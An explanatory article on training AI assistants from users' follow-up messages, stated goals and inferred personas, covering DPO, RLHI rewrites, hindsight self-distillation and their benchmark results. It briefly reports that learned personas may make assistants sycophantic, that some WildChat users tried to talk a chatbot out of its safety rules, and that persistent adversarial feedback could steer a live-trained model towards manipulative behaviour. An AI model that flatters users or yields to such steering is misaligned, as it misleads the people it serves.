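# Training AI assistants on users' stated goals rather than their next message

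## What users ask for, what they want it for, and how assistants learn from them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it further to answer requests, and much of this training relies on evidence about which answers people find good. This evidence usually comes from paid annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Researchers now also look for it among ordinary users, either by studying what a user types after reading an answer or by asking what the user was trying to achieve and whether the answer helped. These two methods can give different results.

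For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which people privately wrote down their thoughts while using an assistant. In the paper's opening example, a user flying to Brazil for a conference in April asked what to prepare. In a private note, which the assistant never received, the user added that they were "not an experienced international traveler" and worried about forgetting something important. The assistant replied with a standard list: passport, visas, tickets, hotel, currency, and clothes for the weather. In a second note, the user called this a helpful start but too generic and cluttered, and complained that it missed the conference. The user then sent a message asking for a checklist in three parts: before departure, what to pack, and after landing.

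The follow-up deals with the clutter. It contains nothing about the conference and nothing about the worry, so a developer who had only the transcript would probably conclude that this user wanted better formatting. (The conference was never a secret, incidentally. The user mentioned it in the very first message, and the assistant ignored it.)

### Four things that are easy to confuse

The *request* is the user's message asking for help. It is usually short. In the ThoughtTrace conversations, the median user message is 13 tokens (words or word fragments) long, compared with 561 for the assistant's replies. The main problem with requests is that they leave things out.

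The *next message*, or follow-up, is what the user types after reading the answer. People write it to get the next piece of help, and any judgment of the last answer is a side effect. Jin and colleagues asked several leading models to guess users' private reactions from the conversation and the follow-up, and two of the wrong guesses show how a follow-up can mislead in either direction.

- A user on the way to the gym asked for a quick meal to prepare, got a suggestion that included microwaveable rice, and wrote back that they had no microwave and wanted other ideas. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied. In fact the user's note praised the answer as detailed and organised, and liked that it included the macros (the amounts of protein, carbohydrate and fat).
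- Another user gave their height and weight and asked for a three-day workout split. The assistant supplied one, along with pages of advice on nutrition, cardio and next steps. The user then asked for a five-day diet plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview inferred satisfaction, but the user's note was irritated: they had wanted the split and nothing else.

These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. But the same researchers found a broader pattern that makes such mistakes likely. Whether users wrote down that they were pleased or displeased, their next message mostly just continued the task.

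A *stated goal* is what the user says, in their own words, they want to achieve, whether or not the assistant saw it at the time. The Brazil traveller's goal was to arrive at a conference abroad with nothing important forgotten. A *reason* is the user's account of why they sent a message, and a *reaction* is their account of what they thought of an answer. Users generally provide this information only when asked. Jin and colleagues warn that people who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt tidier or more extreme preferences, because those are easier to write down. Users' notes also leave out whatever they were not conscious of. These participants were recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, because users of an ordinary chatbot have no incentive to annotate their thoughts.

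A self-report is also not always the right guide to a better answer. The gym user complained about nutrition advice they had never asked for, then requested a diet of 2,200 calories a day, the bottom of the range in that advice. The complaint makes the nutrition section look like a mistake, but the user's next message suggests it was at least somewhat useful.

An *inferred preference* is something a system concludes that a user likes from their behaviour, without the user having said so. Here the author is the system, and the typical error is to read too much into too little. One ChatGPT user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and the system stored the fact that this person loves Nirvana. The case comes from a study at the ACM Web Conference 2026, as described in UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача*, a Ukrainian news agency's report. The researchers examined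 2,050 stored memories from 65 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them on its own initiative. (OpenAI has changed the memory system since they gathered the data.)

Researchers also make inferences like this deliberately. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model condense each user's chat history into a *persona*, a short text summarising the user's traits and preferences. They report that 84.5% of 5,000 users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, prefer a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. The model inferred these preferences from chat logs without asking the users, so someone who used ChatGPT only to draft work emails would presumably be counted as preferring a serious tone.

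From the Brazil conversation, a system might infer that the traveller likes three-part checklists, and go on supplying them long after the trip.

### Where personalisation happens

Personalisation means adapting answers to the individual user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled judgements will learn to be direct and will serve the other 40% poorly. Developers can put information about a particular user in three places.

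The simplest method is to use the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. With ChatGPT's custom instructions, for example, the user writes down what the model should know and how it should respond. This needs no training and takes effect immediately, but space in the prompt is limited, so a long history has to be summarised, which loses detail. Gârbacea also argues that prompts can steer a model's surface behaviour, but that it is hard to use them to change how the model reasons.

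Stored memory keeps information outside the model between conversations. When a new question arrives, the system looks up what seems relevant and adds it to the prompt. Memory therefore still acts through text, but software usually picks that text instead of the user. How the model uses it depends a lot on the accompanying instructions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two contrasting prompts. The ordinary version includes the 20 memories most similar to the user's query and tells the model not to force unrelated ones into the answer. The aggressive version tells the model to use memories proactively and to leave one out only if it is completely unrelated and would actively mislead.

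Memory has become a standard feature of AI assistants. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products that have adopted it. Memory also depends less on explicit instructions from users than it once did. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process was assembling memories automatically from past chats. OpenAI wants this process to pick up both stated constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences, such as a taste for local options in someone who lives near San Francisco. The same post describes an error caused by an outdated memory, in which a user who is back home asks for takeaway and gets a list of places in Singapore because the system's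 memory still places them on last month's trip.

Finally, developers can change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can do this for one user at a time by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a shared model. Gârbacea expects adapters to change behaviour more deeply than prompts can, and to be compact enough to store and swap for millions of users. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such training needs a lot of data about each user, which is often scarce. It also notes that the training can overfit to one person's quirks and costs far more than prompting or retrieval.

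Developers can also train a single shared model on evidence from many users, as most experiments on goals and follow-ups do. ChatGPT combines this with the other two. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use personal-account chats and remembered information to improve its models when the user has left a particular setting on. What one person typed can then affect everyone's answers. ChatGPT users can open and correct a summary of their memory, but they can't do the same with what a model has learned in its weights.

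### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Developers need training examples to change the assistant's weights. The most common kind here is the *preference pair*, two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers while limiting how much it changes from the starting model.

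Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut that needs no separate reward model. They began with a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. They then showed that, for the model that solves the RLHF problem exactly, an answer's reward can be read off from how much more likely that model makes the answer than the starting model did. This leaves one awkward term that is very expensive to compute. But the term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a number that training tries to make small on average across all the preference pairs. For a single pair it is:

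$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier conversation.
- $y_w$ is the better answer (w for "win") and $y_l$ the worse one (l for "lose").
- $r(y)$ is the log-ratio of answer $y$. It is above zero if the model in training makes the answer more likely than the reference model does, and below zero if it makes the answer less likely.
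- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. A larger $\beta$ holds it closer.
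- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and that partway through training the log-ratios for one pair are +2 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. The model gives the better answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does, and the worse answer about 0.37 times. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, which is the probability that the model, treated as a reward model, gives to the correct ordering. The loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.55. Before training, when the model and the reference are identical, both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Training has therefore lowered the loss on this pair, but by less than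 the sevenfold change might suggest. To reach a probability of 0.9 at this $\beta$, the log-ratios would have to be about 22 apart.

Each training step makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one answer's probability and lowering the other's without this weighting, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

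The formula doesn't include the reason one answer is better. Somebody makes that judgement earlier, when choosing the two answers to compare. With the Brazil conversation, a developer could use the original list as the worse answer and have a model write the better one. A rewrite based on the follow-up would sort the same items into three stages, while one based on the reaction would also cut the clutter and cover the conference. The assistant would learn something different from each rewrite, even though the loss function would be the same.

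### Measuring which assistant is better

Most of the experiments report a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge is often a language model that gets the prompt and both answers and picks one. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and shuffled the order of the answers. For dialogue, they asked it which of two responses to a user's query was more helpful.

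Such judges are fast and inexpensive, but their verdicts depend on the information they are given. A judge given only the Brazil traveller's request could detect that an answer had ignored the conference, but not that the user was nervous. A win rate based on the request alone therefore measures how well an answer fits the request, which is not quite the same as how well it serves the user's goal.

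This complicates the main question of whether training on users' goals gives a better assistant than training on their next messages. Either kind of training can also affect the user. An assistant that has learned what someone likes may become sycophantic, agreeing with them when it should correct them. Over months of use, what a person wants may change, and so may what the model has learned to treat as wanted.

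## Rewriting answers from the user's follow-up message

A user who asks for a 2,000-word essay and then replies "i said 2000 + word" has told the assistant what was wrong with its answer. A developer can have a model redo the essay using that message, then train the assistant to write the new version in the first place. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach, using GPT-4 to find signs of dissatisfaction in ChatGPT conversations, summarise what each user seemed to want, and write a new answer to match. This produced 20,281 preference pairs, with the answer that had displeased the user marked as the worse one.

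*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin et al.) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which follows the same pattern and adds a persona for each user and a strict filter on the pairs. In a control, the model redid its answers without seeing the follow-up, and this alone produced most of the improvement.

### From follow-ups to preference pairs

The conversations come from *WildChat* (2024). Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,039,785 conversations, with an average of about two and a half exchanges each.

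Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the follow-ups into four classes. Together with the opening requests, these cover every user message:

| Class | Share of user messages | Example from WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% | a request for 20 summer camp themes |
| New request | 40.40% | "write a long poem about AI", after a greeting |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | "give me 20 more make them creative" |
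| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | "give me 20 more" |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

The rewriting method uses only re-attempts with feedback. These messages average 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests, and make up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn.

The class is broader than its name suggests, though. In one of the paper's own examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a particular world, then asks how different social classes there see it. The second request looks more like a new question than a complaint about the first answer. GPT-4o had little basis for telling the difference, because its prompt contained the user's two requests but not the answer between them.

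When Jin and colleagues labelled the newer ThoughtTrace conversations, they included a class for messages that extend or build on the previous task. That class covered 57.0% of user messages, while re-attempts or revisions made up only 2.9%, compared with 26.51% in WildChat. The two re-attempt figures aren't directly comparable, since the ThoughtTrace participants were paid and many used much better models. But some of the messages counted as re-attempts in WildChat were probably extensions.

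For each re-attempt with feedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, revised the earlier answer. Its prompt contained the follow-up and instructions not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that, to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. The revision and the original formed a preference pair, with the revision as the better answer.

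However, the "original" was Llama's reconstruction of the answer that the user had read. The researchers did not want to train Llama on OpenAI's outputs, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write the assistant's side from the surrounding conversation. If a user told ChatGPT that its essay was too short, Llama's essay may have had a different fault.

Treating a whole follow-up as one correction can also train the assistant on requests that weren't corrections. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a message that corrects a fact, sets a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. They class the correction and the length limit as fixes, because every valid answer to the original task would have to satisfy them. The analogy is an optional refinement, and the poem is irrelevant to improving the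 answer. An assistant trained on a rewrite that obeyed the entire message could learn to use kitchen analogies habitually. Li and colleagues also warn that rewriting models tend to over-edit. A model asked to correct one fact may also reorganise the answer, and the assistant is then trained on the new organisation as if the user had wanted it.

Even a clear correction may apply only to the person who made it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The researchers had a model check whether real feedback of this kind should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the model judged that it should in 47.9% of cases.

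### Adding the persona to the loss

RLHI handles differences between users by giving the model a persona for each one, which lists up to five points about how the user prefers the assistant to respond. The model that writes the persona sees only the user's messages. Jin and colleagues kept only users with at least three conversations, so that there was something to summarise, and dropped those with more than 100, whose messages often came from programs.

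The persona records inferred preferences, not a stated goal. The prompt used to write it covers only how the user likes to be answered, so a persona can record that someone likes statistics without recording what they need them for. It is also somewhat uncertain whose preferences the persona describes, because WildChat had no accounts and researchers link conversations through scrambled IP addresses, which can change and which several people can share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, therefore treats user-level results from WildChat with caution. Even an accurate persona can also encourage sycophancy.

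Training uses DPO with the persona added to the prompt:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x, p)}$$

The only new symbol is $p$, the persona. Here $y_w$ is the rewrite and $y_l$ the original answer, and everything else is as in the basic loss. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which makes it a quantity to maximise.)

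Suppose two users ask the same question, but one then wants a shorter answer and the other a longer one, and their preference pairs contain the same short and long answers in opposite order. Under basic DPO, any margin that lowers the loss on one pair raises it on the other by more, so the total loss is lowest when the model favours neither answer, which leaves the loss at about 0.69 on each pair. If the prompts also include a persona $p$, such as "prefers concise answers" for one user and "prefers detail" for the other, the model can lower both losses at once because the two prompts are different.

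User-Based Rewards, the other variant of RLHI, needs no follow-up, so it can learn from the many requests that never received one. Llama generates 64 candidate answers to a request with the persona in its prompt. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, then scores each candidate based on the conversation and the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates form the preference pair. Training is online, so the model keeps generating new candidates as its weights change. However, apart from the request, the user influences training only through a persona that a model inferred.

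### How much the follow-up contributes

Jin and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 WildChat users whose conversations they had kept out of training. They set aside each user's last five conversations and used the earlier ones to write a persona. At every user turn in the set-aside conversations, the model under test wrote an answer, and OpenAI's o3 compared it with ChatGPT's original answer. For the overall rating, o3 had to judge as the user would, considering instruction-following, quality and fit with the persona.

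The scores below are the percentages of comparisons each model won against ChatGPT. In the right-hand column, the tested model's prompt also included a persona.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Overall rating | Overall rating with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Rewards that ignore personas | 47.9 | 48.4 |
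| Rewards that use personas | 51.3 | 52.5 |

The "rewrites without feedback" row is the control. Llama answered the request again without seeing its earlier answer or the follow-up, and the rest of the procedure matched RLHI. Without persona prompting, this raised the overall rating by 13.8 points. Showing Llama the follow-up added another 5.7, so about 70% of the 19.5-point gain came without the follow-up.

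The 13.8 points probably came from the reward model. The procedure discards a new answer that scores lower than the old one, so the training pairs reflect what the reward model generally scores highly, even when the user's complaint isn't used to write them. The split was similar in the second variant, where rewards that ignored personas raised the rating by 15.4 points and using personas added 3.4.

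The 5.7-point gain is still worthwhile, and it was larger on opening requests than on later turns. On opening requests, the model trained on guided rewrites scored 57.0, compared with 47.2 for the control. On later turns, the scores were 49.9 and 45.9. A larger gain before the user has had a chance to object is consistent with the model having learned to anticipate common complaints.

The guided model's advantage nearly disappeared on standard benchmarks, which involve no particular user. It scored 35.2 to the control's 34.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for answer length) and 51.2 to the control's 50.0 on Arena-Hard. The untrained model scored about 21 on each.

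A weakness of the o3 ratings is that the judge's persona came from the same prompt that Jin and colleagues used to write personas for training. A high personalisation score therefore means that answers fit a language model's summary of the user, which may differ from what the user would have said.

In the human study, ten participants each compared answers at 50 randomly chosen turns, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, and the model trained on persona-based rewards to the untrained one 74.0% of the time. The participants were standing in for the WildChat users, but the study is still good evidence that the training worked. It doesn't show how much the follow-ups contributed, because the paper reports no human comparison with the control.

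In a separate mathematics experiment, the researchers took 10,000 flawed solutions in which human annotators had marked the mistakes. They then simulated a user who pointed to the first bad step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the resulting rewrites, without personas, raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This experiment also lacked a control in which the model rewrote solutions without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from simply trying again.

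The number of users providing feedback also mattered. The main training set drew on 1,268 users, most of whom contributed only a few interactions. A set of similar size from just 10 heavy users gave consistently lower win rates, and adding more data from those 10 helped less, presumably because the model learned a lot that was specific to them.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, made a similar comparison and got mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback in WildChat, either with the follow-up or from the original request alone, then fine-tuned two small models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, using the follow-up raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral-7B's from 5.77 to 6.32. On the longer and more demanding WildBench, it lowered Vicuna's score from 27.97 to 23.38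 and Mistral's from 51.66 to 31.80.

One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already well specified. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Differences in method could also explain the disagreement, since unlike RLHI, they used no personas or reward-model filter and trained only on the better answers. Jin and colleagues also found that training on the better answers alone worked less well than DPO.

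### What the filter removes

RLHI's guided rewrites raised the user-based score by 23.4 points with the filter (22.4 in the paper's main results) but by only 2.5 without it. The unfiltered rewrites, though written with the follow-up in view, raised the score far less than filtered rewrites written without seeing the follow-up, so choosing which pairs to train on mattered more than showing the model what the user had said.

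A pair had to pass four tests:

- The rewrite's reward, which takes the persona into account, was no lower than the original's.
- The original answer was at least 1,878 long (the paper gives no unit, but presumably this means characters).
- The original's reward was at least −1.
- The gap between the two rewards was no more than 1.

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed the reasoning behind the last three. They argued that bad prompts tend to produce short, poor answers and that ambiguous prompts produce answers of widely varying quality, so a developer can detect bad prompts by looking at the answers. Applying such tests to 20,000 WildChat prompts reduced the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 8.9% and the share of potentially unsafe ones from 12.27% to zero.

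WildChat needs this kind of cleaning. Zhao and colleagues found that 10.46% of user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic detectors, and some users tried to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules. A rewrite that gave such users what they asked for would make a poor training example.

Comparing the rewrite with the original answer also identifies follow-ups that were not corrections. If Llama rewrites the answer about hoods to deal mainly with social classes, the rewrite may no longer answer the user's first question. A reward model given only that question should then score the rewrite lower than the original.

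But the same test can also reject good rewrites. If the user had wanted to know about social classes all along but hadn't said so, the rewrite would be the right answer to learn from, yet a reward model that had not seen the follow-up would still give it a lower score.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of showing the follow-up to a reward model, using another reward model and WildChat answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten with the follow-up as guidance. When the reward model was shown the follow-up, it preferred the guided rewrite to the original 84% of the time. Without the follow-up, it did so 46% of the time, so filtering this way would have discarded more than half of the rewrites. Against a fresh answer written without feedback, the guided rewrite won 44% of the time with the follow-up and 9% without it. RLHI's reward model was given a user persona, so its filter may have discarded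 a smaller share.

The other tests have drawbacks too. The length rule excludes every pair whose original answer was short, including many from users who wanted more detail. The limit on the reward gap is harder to justify for rewrites than it was in its original setting. Yu and colleagues compared one model's answers to the same prompt, where a wide gap could suggest a vague request (though they acknowledge that prompts with wide gaps are not always bad). In RLHI, the model writes one of the two answers with extra help from the user. A wide gap may mean that the help was useful, in which case the filter removes some of the largest improvements.

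In a related finding, Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a language-model judge often preferred revisions that had not dealt with the user's complaint. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise 1,000 answers that had drawn feedback from real users, both with and without that feedback. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For Qwen, the figures were 53% and 26%. For the cases in which only the revision made with feedback succeeded, they asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the successful one in just 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's.

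Those percentages are not very reliable, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had dealt with a real user's complaint. Agreement was much stronger in a companion experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors themselves. In that experiment, the judge chose correctly in 54.6% of Gemini's cases and 80.9% of Qwen's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that models are poor at recognising when a revision fixes a fault they would not have found themselves, and that judges tend to favour improvements in style.

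The o3 judge may well share this weakness, because it had access to the persona and the conversation so far but not to the user's follow-up message. If it missed some of the improvements that these messages made possible, the 5.7 points understate how much the follow-ups helped.

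## Training a model to match or predict the next message

Rewriting requires a second answer and usually a filter to check that the second answer is better than the first. Some newer methods skip the rewrite and use the user's follow-up directly in the training loss. They do this in two ways that are easy to confuse.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies that yes, water is wet. The user then complains, "I said YES or NO only."

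- Training to *match* moves the model towards the answer it would have given if it had already read the complaint. Next time it should write "YES" and stop.
- Training to *predict* teaches the model that a user who gets a full sentence here is likely to complain. The model's own answers improve only if something puts that forecast to use.

Training a model only to predict users' messages produces a user simulator rather than an assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models this way on real conversations, and they learned to open a conversation, follow up and eventually end it. Developers normally train an assistant on the assistant's messages instead. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, keeps the user's messages in the context but excludes them from the assistant's loss.

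### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues split each conversation into triples, each containing the history $x$ (including the latest request), the assistant's answer $y$ and the user's follow-up $o$. A conversation with four follow-ups gives four triples with overlapping histories.

The model then processes the same answer twice, with the same weights. The first prompt contains only the history, while the second also contains the follow-up, introduced as "a future user message" that should guide the answer. Models are often good at fixing an answer once a user has complained about it, so the version with the follow-up can act as a teacher for the version without it. This is a form of *self-distillation*, which means training a model to answer without some extra information as it would answer with it.

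Neither pass writes a new answer. Each one only gives probabilities for the tokens of the original answer, and the method compares the two token by token:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

- $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ is everything in the answer before it.
- $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the token's probability when the prompt contains only the history.
- $q_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$ is its probability when the prompt also contains the follow-up.
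- $A_i$ is the log-ratio for that token. If it is positive, the follow-up made the token more likely, and training raises the token's probability. If it is negative, training lowers it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, as in the DPO loss.

For the water question, suppose (with invented numbers) that after writing "YES" the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a comma and 0.4 to ending the answer. With the complaint in the prompt, these become 0.05 and 0.95. The log-ratio is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.48, for the comma and about +0.87 for stopping. The word "YES" should have a log-ratio near zero, because the user didn't dispute it. Training therefore acts mainly on the place where the answer went wrong, whereas a preference pair has only one label for each whole answer.

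The full loss compares the two passes over every token the model could have written at each position, not only the one it chose:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\;\|\;\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The bar means that the hindsight probabilities are held fixed as the target, so training changes only the probabilities the model gives without the follow-up. At a single position, this KL is the negative of the average log-ratio, weighted by how likely the model is to write each token. After "YES" it is −(0.6 × −2.48 + 0.4 × 0.87), or about 1.14. Kleine Buening and colleagues used an estimate in their experiments that takes less computation and is based only on the tokens that appear in the answer. They prove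 that it gives the same update on average.

With live users, the algorithm is a loop:

1. The model answers a request.
2. The user replies. (If the user leaves instead, the model learns nothing from that answer.)
3. The model scores its own answer again with the reply in the prompt.
4. A training step moves the model towards the hindsight probabilities, and the updated model handles the next message.

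Li and colleagues, who re-implemented the method as a baseline, note that it needs no new answers, no preference pairs and no reward model. That makes it simple, but it also removes the filter on which RLHI's guided rewrites depended so heavily. Everything now rests on how well the model interprets the follow-up. (Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises a hidden user reward.)

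### Results on WildChat conversations

In RLHI, Llama regenerated the assistant's side of the WildChat conversations, so a user's complaint might not fit the new answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the original answers, so every follow-up matches the answer before it. But the model then learns from text it might never have written itself, which they acknowledge biases the loss relative to the live version.

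The data came from the feedback-rich conversations behind WildFeedback, without GPT-4's rewrites. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations had no follow-up, and the remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 triples.

The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
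|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding, the only decline of more than 0.1 points. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. Qwen3-4B also made the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, where the other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.6. However, they had tuned the learning rate on Qwen3-4B.

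Selecting conversations that contained feedback helped but wasn't essential. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7 instead of 51.9, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The gains apparently didn't come from imitating ChatGPT, since ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But the paper has no equivalent of the RLHI control, which produced most of that method's improvement without the follow-up. Deleting the follow-up wouldn't work as a control here, because the two passes would be identical and the loss would be zero. A better control would pair each answer with a message from another conversation and train on that. Without such a run, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on what users wrote and how much on the model re-evaluating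 an answer under a new prompt.

### Follow-ups that aren't about the answer

The paper does include a smaller test of this kind that involves no training. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the log-ratios for 24 example exchanges, some with relevant follow-ups and some without. In one, the user wanted an email redone in a formal tone, and informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative values. In another, the user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?". The values for that exchange were all close to zero, so training on it would change almost nothing. Unrelated messages sometimes gave slightly positive values, as if changing the subject were a mild sign of approval.

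This is an advantage over the rewriting methods, which need a classifier to separate corrections from new requests. But a follow-up can be on topic without being a correction. The gym user in ThoughtTrace asked for a diet plan after getting a workout split. A model shown that message in advance would probably add more about diet to the workout answer, although the user complained in a private note that the answer already contained too much besides the split. Jin and colleagues classed 57.0% of ThoughtTrace messages as extending or building on the previous task, and the examples with unrelated follow-ups provide little evidence about such messages.

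The follow-up can also contain information the model couldn't have known when it answered, such as that the user is vegan. Training then pushes the model towards suggesting vegan recipes to everyone. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) tries to fix this by giving both the teacher and the student a written set of hypotheses about the user, while only the teacher gets the next message. The student's prompt then includes information it could have used to work out the better answer.

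Other replies show that the agent failed but not where. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a customer-service agent makes up a customer's identity details and looks them up, and the system responds only that it found no such user. The paper's method condenses later events into a short note for each turn, which helps the teacher find the step where the agent went wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) instead extracts from each live reply both an evaluation of the last action and an indication of what to do differently.

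### Adapting to one simulated user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether the loop could adapt a model to an individual. Qwen3-4B summarised forum posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's replies and judged the results. The trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. It did as well as the untrained model with the user's preferences in its prompt, and sometimes better.

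When the researchers switched the user to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones. The preferences were for avoiding emojis, filler praise, and long lists with heavy formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge in this experiment because smaller models were too unreliable.

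The model learned impressively fast, but the simulated users made it easy. Their prompt told them to comment on the assistant's answer only in relation to their profile. The judge worked from the same profile and was told to ignore factual correctness. Real users mostly carry on with the task and make far fewer clear statements about style. Learning quickly from a handful of replies is also risky. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't tell benign from adversarial feedback, so a persistent user could steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour.

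### Skipping answers that need no change

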